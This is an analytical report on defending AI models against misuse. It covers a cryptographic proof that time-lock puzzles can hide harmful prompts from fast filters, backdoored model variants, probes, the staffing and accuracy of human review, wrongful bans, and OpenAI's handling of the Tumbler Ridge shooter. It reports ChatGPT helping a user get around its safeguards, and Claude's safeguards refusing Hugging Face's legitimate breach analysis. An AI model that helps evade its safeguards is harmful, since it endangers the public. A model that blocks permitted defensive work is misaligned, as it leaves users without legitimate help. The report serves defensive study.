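Anyone who doesn't know p and q apparently has to start with r and square it t times. More computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the previous result. The creator can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is much smaller. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver has to square ten times. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Both methods give 16, but when t is in the billions the shortcut saves a huge amount of work.

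In the proof, the attacker uses the puzzle's solution to encrypt a harmful request and hides the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built to look for such puzzles can solve it and recover the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can barely distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

Leaving out some technical conditions, the theorem is as follows. For every model M and every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts G, there exist a modified model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′ such that:

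- for every harmful request in a specified set, M′ responds to the disguised version from G′ almost exactly as M responds to the original;
- M′ and M behave identically on nearly all innocent prompts from G;
- no filter that runs much faster than M′ can do more than slightly better than chance at distinguishing prompts from G′ and prompts from G.

In the theorem, "there exist" means only that someone could build a model with this weakness, not that Claude or ChatGPT has it, and Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of their M′ contrived. The claim about filters is much stronger, because the same M′ and G′ defeat every fast filter. Retraining the filter therefore doesn't help, and testing M′ on ordinary prompts would probably not reveal the problem. This should worry a company that has to guard somebody else's model without being able to inspect it.

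The theorem also defines "much faster" precisely. It covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1. A model with 27 billion parameters performs roughly 54 billion operations per token, and a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters performs about 8 billion. If we treat these operations as steps and ignore other constants, ε = 0.5 gives a limit of about 230,000 operations, so the theorem does not cover the classifier. With ε = 0.99 the limit is about 42 billion, and the theorem probably does cover it. So it is far from clear that the theorem covers the filters companies use.

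Ball and colleagues also prove variants with different assumptions:

| Type of filter | What the proof constructs | Cryptographic assumption | Filters ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter (main theorem) | A model that can solve the hidden puzzle | RSA-based time-lock puzzles are secure | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompt filter, secret key | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
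| Prompt filter, public key | A model with a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |
| Output filter | A model that hides harm in its answers, and a standard of harm that counts them as harmful | RSA-based time-lock puzzles are secure | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation. The two variants with keys describe a model with a deliberate back door. They matter if someone might have tampered with the model, but much less if the provider trusts its own training.

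The result for output filters is less worrying than it looks in the table, because the proof also constructs its own standard of harm. Under that standard, recognizing harm means solving a puzzle that neither a feasible filter nor a human reader could solve. Ball and colleagues have in mind harm that emerges only when somebody acts on the answer, as with a complicated business plan with bad consequences. Instructions for a weapon are different, because the user has to be able to understand them.

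### Whether the assumptions survived autumn 2026

In October 2026, AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which many other results had relied on. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, OpenAI's new algorithm has a running time of roughly

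2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

Ball and colleagues don't assume this hypothesis, so their theorems still hold. The new running time is still far from polynomial, and one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks. Fortnow also predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm will never beat existing methods for solving such formulas in practice.

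The theorem does not depend on the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths conjectures, which were also disproved that autumn, because the time-lock puzzle uses neither. Like the theorem, those conjectures concern modest differences in running time. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains that they ruled out algorithms substantially faster than n² for finding three numbers that add up to zero, and substantially faster than n³ for finding the shortest routes in a network.

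A proof that P = NP would do far more damage. One-way functions wouldn't exist and factoring would be easy, so every assumption in the table would fail. The secret-key construction would still work for a single message, because that version needs no assumption. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers shouldn't expect AI to settle it soon.

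A more immediate threat to the main theorem is that the cryptography it relies on could be broken. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the affected systems. Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve protocols, which rely on a different problem from the factoring behind RSA. If only those protocols are affected, the time-lock puzzle still holds. But the companies haven't said that RSA is safe, and a filter that could factor n quickly could use the creator's shortcut to solve the puzzle. A small improvement in factoring would only require larger primes, but a fast method would defeat the proof.

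The other assumptions look more secure. Fortnow is almost certain that the new weaknesses don't affect private-key encryption or secure hash functions, which are the practical candidates for one-way functions. The public-key variant doesn't depend on RSA, and the companies say the US government's post-quantum encryption standards are unaffected.

Puzzles based on lattice problems, which underlie much post-quantum cryptography, might eventually replace the RSA puzzle. Researchers have already built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with other puzzles. Lattices are also under new scrutiny because Anthropic has published an algorithm that could in theory solve some puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers (Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). It is unclear how far the algorithm affects lattice-based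 time-lock puzzles.

If the main theorem's assumption turned out to be false, it would no longer prove that filters must fail, but filters would still fail in the ways researchers have measured.

### What a provider should conclude

These theorems are consistent with a filter that misses half of all harmful prompts and with one that misses one in a billion. They also don't establish how much work an attacker needs to do or whether the resulting answer is useful. A provider can learn these things only by testing. It would be a mistake to give up on filters just because they can't be perfect.

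The theorems do count against any claim that a filter is complete. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, reach a similar conclusion without cryptography. To prove that a defense works, researchers need a formal definition of success and a limit on what the attacker can do. Work on image classifiers had both, because researchers could limit how much an attacker changed each pixel, yet the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. With language models, "harmful" has no formal definition and a user can type anything. Rando and colleagues conclude that nobody can formally quantify the security of existing language model defenses.

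An opposing view is that a complex system of defenses may be secure enough if it works with high probability. That seems right for spam or petty fraud, where an occasional failure does limited damage. The view is harder to accept when one answer could contribute to a catastrophe, because the provider then needs a very low probability of failure and has only tests to show that it has achieved one.

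Relying on a small external filter alone is a bad idea even without time-lock puzzles, because the filter may pass a request in a language or disguise that only the model understands, and the model may then answer it. A cascade has the same weakness at its first stage. Offline analysis can use as much computation as the model did, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it, but it comes too late to withhold the answer.

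Ball and colleagues object that if a filter is as capable as the model it checks, the provider might as well use the filter in place of the model, and someone would still have to make the filter safe. This objection is less persuasive when a provider runs an expensive filter on only a few percent of its traffic. Two models of similar ability can also make different mistakes, so checking one with the other may help even if neither is fully trustworthy.

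### Filters that use the model's own activations

The main theorem's central assumption is that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it would have to solve the puzzle itself. Linear probes avoid this assumption because they read the model's activations. Once M′ has solved the puzzle and started to act on the harmful request, its activations should contain some trace of that request, and a probe that uses very little compute might be able to detect it. The difference in computing power between the filter and the model therefore matters much less.

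This removes the proof that the filter must fail, without proving that it will work. Someone who built M′ maliciously could try to make it represent the request in a form that the probe doesn't recognize. Even with an ordinary model, the probe may miss harmful content that is easy to detect in the activations, because the content is unlike anything in the probe's training data. Glukhov and colleagues exclude methods based on internal representations from their analysis, and expect that reliable detection would be hard to guarantee. The measured failure rates of probes, which vary widely with design and type of attack, support their caution.

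A probe that checked only the user's message could miss a disguised request that the model hasn't yet deciphered. Anthropic's probe keeps scoring during the reply. A company that uses another provider's model through an API usually can't run a probe, because it receives the text but not the activations.

Access to activations barely weakens the composition argument. If the fired technician and a hospital administrator asked about backup schedules in the same words, their questions would produce the same activations, so no probe could tell the two people apart.

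## How many flags can people review, and how well do they judge them?

A reviewer who reads the fired technician's earlier messages can sometimes tell the technician from a hospital administrator who asks the same question. The review takes minutes, while a classifier takes a fraction of a second, so people can review only a tiny share of a provider's traffic.

### The size of the queue

Suppose a provider handles a billion exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The detector flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges and about 500,000 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of the 509,000 flags are harmful. If each flag takes two minutes to review and each reviewer spends eight hours a day reviewing, the provider needs about 2,100 reviewers on duty every day, or roughly 3,000 on staff if each works five days a week.

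The provider could instead put a triage model between the detector and the reviewers. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the true cases and removes 99% of the false ones. The queue shrinks to 13,100 flags, which 55 people can review, and overall recall falls to 81%.

| | Harmful exchanges in the queue | Harmless exchanges in the queue | Precision | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% | about 2,100 |
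| Detector and triage | 8,100 | 5,000 | 62% | 55 |
| Detector and triage, after rewording | 2,025 | 5,000 | 29% | 29 |

Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged exchange is harmful by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

(1 / 99,999) × (0.90 / 0.0005) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 1.62

Odds of 1.62 to 1 correspond to a precision of 62%. The last factor is the hardest to achieve, because the triage model has to identify harmless exchanges that the detector flagged as harmful. If it removed only 90% of them, the queue would have 58,100 flags, 14% of them harmful, and the provider would need about 240 reviewers.

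The last row of the table shows what happens if adversaries reword their requests and halve recall at both stages, from 90% to 45%. The provider misses four in five harmful exchanges. The review queue also falls by about half, to about 7,000 flags, which a manager could easily mistake for good news.

Precision also drops, but this doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the queue would contain the same 2,025 harmful and 5,000 harmless cases if adversaries had reworded nothing and harmful exchanges had fallen from 10,000 to 2,500 a day. A smaller queue is therefore not evidence of safety either. The provider needs information from outside the queue, such as a sample of unflagged traffic, to tell the two situations apart.

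### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI also reviews cases in stages. In the process it described in April 2026, trained reviewers first read a flagged exchange in context, working in secure systems that limit their access to user information.

Reviewers can pass a case on or dismiss it, and they can also find that the user broke the rules or may carry out an act of violence. A user can break the rules without being dangerous, for example by asking for prohibited instructions out of curiosity, and someone who is planning an attack may ask only permitted questions.

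A few cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which can end in a referral to the police. Investigators assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user who plans violence may never mention a target, a method or a time. This is sensible, but it also makes two investigators more likely to reach different conclusions about the same conversation.

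The April description doesn't include the number of reviewers, the time they spend on each case or how often they disagree. It implies that people assess every flagged account or conversation, whereas OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the team "may" review flagged content. The second version is more plausible for a service as large as ChatGPT.

### What a better detector saves

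A provider can also shorten the queue by improving the first detector. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images, including images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag is then about twice as likely to be correct, since 1/0.52 is roughly 1.9. (Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) attributes the 48% to tests with partner companies, but the partners' results seem to be separate.)

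This would save reviewers nearly half their work. But doubling the precision could mean going from 1% to 2% or from 40% to nearly 80%. The partners' results give some idea of the actual precision. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare, because fal's covers only high-confidence flags and invideo AI's depends on its rules for banning users.

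Other companies may get very different results. ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source safety tools, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. For example, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has 99% precision if half the images are abusive, but 8% if one in a thousand is. A company that planned its review team around the 99% figure would be badly understaffed.

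An overall count of the abusive images found can also hide large differences between groups of children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as showing Black children two and a half to four times as often. Reviewers can't correct this, because the missed images never reach them.

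OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these numbers, as Rodriguez and colleagues argue. According to an earlier article in Tech Policy Press, safety teams without such figures set the wrong thresholds and put reviewers in the wrong places.

The savings may not apply to conversations. An image usually contains most of the evidence a reviewer needs, but whether a question about a hospital's backups is harmful depends on who asks it and why.

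### How accurate are reviewers?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they uphold 90% of the harmful flags and 5% of the harmless ones, and that each upheld flag leads to a ban. With triage, they would correctly ban 7,290 users a day and wrongly ban 250. Without triage, they would correctly ban 8,100 and wrongly ban 25,000. About three-quarters of those bans would be mistakes, because nearly all the flags under review would be harmless.

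AI companies publish very little about how accurate their reviewers actually are, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

Even on short texts, people often disagree. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, had about ten crowd workers judge whether each of a large set of Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

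A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The workers scored 0.45, so they disagreed a little more than half as often as chance would predict. Trained staff with a detailed policy would probably do better, but a Wikipedia comment is much easier to judge than a conversation of several hours in which the user says they have permission to attack a network.

People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading conversations is a different task, so these exact numbers surely don't apply. But a reviewer whose last fifty cases were all harmless has the same reason to expect the next one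 to be harmless too. This is another argument for triage, since at 1.8% precision a reviewer would see about four harmful cases in a day of 240.

The opposite error is trusting the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of studies mostly from medicine, found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Clinicians can examine the patient, but a reviewer of chatbot conversations usually has only the text, often with the detector's category and a written explanation. The reviewer may find it easier to agree with the detector than to search a long conversation for evidence that it is wrong.

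Security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts from a company's computer systems, are probably the closest parallel to reviewing the logs of AI agents. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed such analysts, who complained of large numbers of false alarms. Many of these were "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly detected something unusual that had a legitimate explanation, such as an authorised security test. Analysts can often settle such a case by asking a colleague, which a provider's reviewer can't do.

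### Language and expertise

Some reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a case, such as familiarity with a dialect, however much of the conversation they read. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that people were less likely to label the same tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English.

The problem is worse when the reviewer doesn't speak the language. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, while hate speech was spreading on the site in Myanmar. Machine translation has improved greatly since then and lets a provider cover far more languages, but it can still lose slang and local references, which people trying to avoid detection have good reason to use.

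Technical subjects are difficult in a similar way. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a test made up of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with full access to the web and over half an hour spent on each question. Guessing would have scored 25%. The questions were deliberately hard to look up, so they exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary moderation. A reviewer of a suspicious biology conversation also doesn't need to answer the user's question, only to recognize what the answer could be used for. But a reviewer with two minutes and no training in biology would probably still do badly.

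Current models know far more biology than most moderators do, so they can help moderators judge flagged biology content. But a moderator may then simply repeat the model's opinion, in which case the provider is paying for human review without getting an independent judgment.

### Long conversations and agent logs

The two-minute estimate is also optimistic. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads 500 words in two minutes and needs 40 minutes for a 10,000-word conversation. If the 13,100 flags left after triage took 40 minutes on average, the provider would need about 1,100 reviewers instead of 55.

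Agent logs can be even longer, and much of the text is commands and program output. The reviewer has to work out what happened as well as what the user asked for. For example, an agent may have written a destructive command without running it, or run it on a test copy.

A detector that marks the suspicious step, as Reflection AI's probe does, could save most of this time. But a reviewer who reads only the marked step may miss the message where the user gave permission, and will miss any harmful step the detector didn't mark. It seems better for the reviewer to start at the marked step, with access to the rest of the log and enough time to look through it.

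### What the work does to people

In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the mental health risks to child abuse investigators as one reason to use classifiers, which can reduce how much traumatic material a person has to view.

Triage makes this harder because it divides the harmful cases among far fewer people. In the illustration, the number of harmful cases that people read falls only slightly, from 9,000 to 8,100 a day, but each reviewer's daily share rises from about four to about 150. This may be bearable if the cases are attempts at fraud, but it would be terrible for someone who reads about child abuse or planned killings.

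The provider should therefore limit how many disturbing cases each person reviews and rotate people between subjects, even though this requires more staff than the 55 in the calculation. The extra staff are also worth paying for because experienced reviewers who leave take their knowledge of earlier cases with them.

### Banning the wrong person

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known online as log4j for "cyber abuse", two days after the researcher published an analysis of the software in their own Samsung television. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised because it had been "incorrectly deactivated", according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). By then, an OpenAI researcher had said publicly that most such blocks were accidents, because the boundary is hard to draw, and that the company had never banned reverse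 engineering in its coding tool, Codex.

Claude Code users reported similar restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (2026). log4j's story rests mainly on the researcher's own posts, but the apology leaves little doubt that the ban was a mistake. The researcher had a large audience, so we don't know whether a less prominent user would have got the account back as quickly.

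Users without a large following tell similar stories on OpenAI's forum. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter, tanwe, says the ban followed a request to screen the CVs of security specialists, which contained phrases such as "penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a system). By this account, OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another, but a member of staff took up the case after the recruiter posted on the forum. If the story is accurate, anyone who read the conversation should have spotted the mistake within a minute.

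Other disputes concern what happens after OpenAI admits a mistake. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student who studies language model security says that a human reviewer withdrew the warning that led to a ban, but that the account stayed locked. The student blames an automated "final decision" that the reviewer's finding didn't override. The user who wrote *Account Deactivated* also says that OpenAI admitted an error and promised to restore access, but never did. In both cases, the failure was in carrying out the decision, so reading the conversations more carefully would not have helped.

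Sometimes accounts were closed without anyone judging the user. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about reports of a bug, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had closed some accounts by mistake.

These posts are a poor guide to how common wrongful bans are. People who lose an account unfairly have more reason to post than people who deserved the ban, and some posters may be leaving out what they did. The posts are much better evidence of how the process can fail.

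False positives can also hinder defenders. 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use Claude to analyse the logs of a break-in. Claude's safeguards treated much of the analysis as an attack, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

### Notice and appeal

An appeal gives the reviewer facts that the log doesn't contain. OpenAI asks users for any relevant context. If someone else may have used the account, it also asks for the dates and any unauthorised card charges. The recruiter offered evidence that could distinguish a recruiter from an attacker: job postings, proof of the company's web domain and the original prompts.

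Users can explain a flagged conversation only if they know which one was flagged. A notice that says only "cyber abuse" could refer to any of several hundred conversations. Since a full explanation would also help an adversary, a reasonable compromise is to name the rule, the date and the general subject of the conversation, but not the detector or the phrase that triggered the flag. An adversary learns only a little from this, because they already know what they asked for.

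The volume of appeals is large but manageable. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day, which about 70 reviewers could handle at 15 minutes each. It issued 11.4 million bans in the same period, or about 63,000 a day, which would take over 260 reviewers even at two minutes each. Automated bans with careful human review of appeals therefore need far fewer reviewers than careful review of every ban in advance.

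This may be acceptable for fake accounts that a spammer has just opened, but it is hard to defend for someone who depends on the account for work, since most banned users never appeal and those who do may wait weeks.

### What the review desk needs

The reviewer should see the flagged passage, what came before and after it, the account's earlier flags and, for an agent, which commands actually ran. For a business account, the reviewer also needs to know which end user sent the request. To reduce automation bias, the provider can hide the detector's explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. This takes slightly longer, but it also records how often the reviewer agrees with the detector before seeing its explanation.

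Some tools sort the review queue by how likely each case is to be harmful. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends one from Google that gives higher priority to images and videos more likely to contain abuse. For misuse in general, the provider should also consider how serious the harm would be and whether anyone can still prevent it. Reviewers should look at a case with a 30% chance that a user is about to attack someone before one with a 95% chance that a user is writing spam.

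Sorting by the detector's score alone also helps an adaptive adversary, because rewording lowers the score and pushes the case to the bottom of the queue. Reviewers should therefore look at some low-scoring cases every day, and cases should move up the queue the longer they wait.

**Second opinions.** Suppose two people review each case separately and a third decides when they disagree. If each upholds 90% of harmful flags and 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the group upholds

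3(0.90)²(0.10) + (0.90)³ ≈ 97%

of the harmful flags and, by the same formula, about 0.7% of the harmless ones. In the illustration with triage, wrongful bans fall from 250 a day to about 36, and correct bans rise from 7,290 to about 7,870. The number of reviewers rises from 55 to about 117.

The real benefit would be smaller, because reviewers who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and should have different expertise where possible. A provider that can't do this for every case could reserve it for permanent bans and reports to the police. An appeal should always go to someone who had no part in the original decision.

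**Time limits.** Every hour of delay gives a real attacker more attempts, so urgent cases need a first look within minutes. Less urgent cases can wait, but the provider still needs enough people to keep up. Fifty reviewers can handle 12,000 two-minute cases a day. If 13,100 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 1,100 a day, and after a month a new case waits almost three days.

Temporary restrictions give reviewers more time. When OpenAI warns a user about child abuse material, it now also pauses their access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeated violations, according to Newsroom America. If nobody has reviewed the case when such a pause ends, access should return automatically unless the possible harm is very serious.

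Providers also need a deadline for acting on successful appeals. One decision should restore the login, API access and any prepaid credit, and cancel any automated action that would lock the account again. Someone should then check that the user can log in.

**Blind test cases.** The provider can measure its reviewers by mixing cases with known answers into the queue without telling them which ones they are. To estimate a reviewer's recall to within five percentage points when it is around 90%, it needs about

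1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138

harmful test cases. At 12 a day, or 5% of the reviewer's work, this takes between two and three weeks. The tests also make harmful cases less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number. Obvious threats alone wouldn't test whether reviewers can judge harder cases, so the provider should include recent examples of disguised misuse, along with harmless cases that look bad, such as the recruiter's CVs and the researcher's television. Experts should agree on the answers beforehand, and cases they can't agree on are better used for training than for scoring.

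## When should a provider report a user to the police?

A mistaken report to the police is much harder to undo than a mistaken ban, which a provider can reverse even if it takes weeks. Once the police have a name and a transcript, they decide whether to file the report away, visit the user or make an arrest. But a provider that stays silent may be the only party that knew about a real threat. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025 and did not call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who killed eight people eight months later.

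### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the case. Journalists have added details from unnamed insiders and the chat logs. The victims' lawyers have made further allegations, some of which OpenAI denies.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, in O'Leary's words, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

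The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) adds that, over several days, the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to people familiar with the matter, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

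In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege its investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints filed in September 2026 allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, was involved, and denies that public relations played any part.

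After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. In September, the magazine *Mother Jones* published the first description of the logs' contents. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had read large parts of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarizes the findings: the two accounts contained long violent fantasies, the last exchanges took place on the day of the attack, and ChatGPT had helped the user get around its safeguards.

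On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that another 27 people were wounded.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI within two weeks and threatened legislation if it didn't change its practices, according to Osman (2026), in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*. In a letter a day after that report, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under its revised criteria if it discovered it today. The company had revised the criteria "several months ago", and Global News asked exactly when. The date matters because, if the change came well before the attack,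 OpenAI could have used the new criteria to reassess accounts it had already banned. Solomon later asked the company to reassess messages flagged over the previous year, and The Logic reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the minister it was already doing so.

Altman apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

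The parents of a girl critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting sued OpenAI in March, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that seven families sued in April, thirty more complaints followed on September 2, and the province had sued too by late September. By November there were 41 lawsuits. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss them all, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots.

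OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's chats confidential. In early December, a US federal judge rejected that attempt and ordered the records released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Outsiders may soon be able to judge how serious the June conversations looked.

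OpenAI is in a separate dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then went to court to end the whole investigation, according to *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* (Holliday, 2026). The commissioner is examining how ChatGPT uses personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so even a full investigation might not explain why OpenAI didn't call the police.

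### Which stage failed?

Detection worked the first time. OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). People then read them and banned the user.

It is harder to tell whether the reviewers misread the evidence or read it correctly and applied a threshold that was too high. O'Leary's statement suggests the threshold was the problem, since the company says the same account would lead to a referral under the new one. The eight-month gap also suggests this. In June, Van Rootselaar's attack the following February was not imminent in any ordinary sense, so even a reviewer who could foresee it might have decided that the case fell short.

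If the plaintiffs are right, however, the investigators judged the threat correctly and recommended a referral, and the mistake was overruling them. A more flexible threshold wouldn't fix that. The provider would need to record who rejects an investigator's recommendation, and why.

OpenAI failed to enforce the ban, since the same person kept using ChatGPT through a second account. Such a failure matters more when a provider decides not to refer the user to the police, because the ban is then the only thing keeping the user off the service. A ban may also leave the provider knowing less about the user. OpenAI could no longer watch the first account for signs of a developing plan, and it didn't know that the second account belonged to the same person.

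We don't know whether detection failed on the second account because, according to Follman, OpenAI has declined to say whether its systems ever flagged it. Either they missed a known kind of danger from a person they had caught before, or they flagged the account and someone should explain how the flag was handled.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Officers who already knew about the danger might have done nothing more, or the chat logs might have persuaded them to keep the guns out of the house. The case is strong evidence that OpenAI's process was inadequate, but much weaker evidence about how many attacks a better process would prevent.

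### How the wording changed

OpenAI described its policy publicly in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), two months after the ban, and again in the community safety post of April 2026:

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Response | OpenAI "may refer" the case | OpenAI notifies the police |
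| Details required | Not specified | The user need not mention a target, method or time |
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers and investigators, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |

The April text replaces "may refer" with a plain statement that OpenAI notifies the police, but the company still has plenty of discretion because it decides whether a risk is imminent and credible. The text also drops "serious physical", which could bring in threats such as stalking, but adds "credible", which could exclude angry talk that nobody believes.

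Both versions include "imminent", although it is the word that fits Tumbler Ridge worst. According to the April post, there may be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" even without a stated plan. A potential risk of imminent violence is a much looser test than an imminent risk, and an outsider can't tell which one investigators apply.

American law may partly explain why the word has survived. The Stored Communications Act restricts what many online services can give the government without legal process. It makes an exception for emergencies, when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled, but cautious lawyers would probably want a referral to fit the exception. If so, lowering the threshold might require changing the law as well as company policy.

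OpenAI also said in the August post that it did not tell the police about people at risk of self-harm, out of respect for their privacy. Many cases will involve a risk both to the user and to others. Van Rootselaar's accounts contained images of violence to others and of self-harm, and she killed herself after the attack.

### More than 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. If the two periods are typical, OpenAI now contacts the police about urgent concerns far more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

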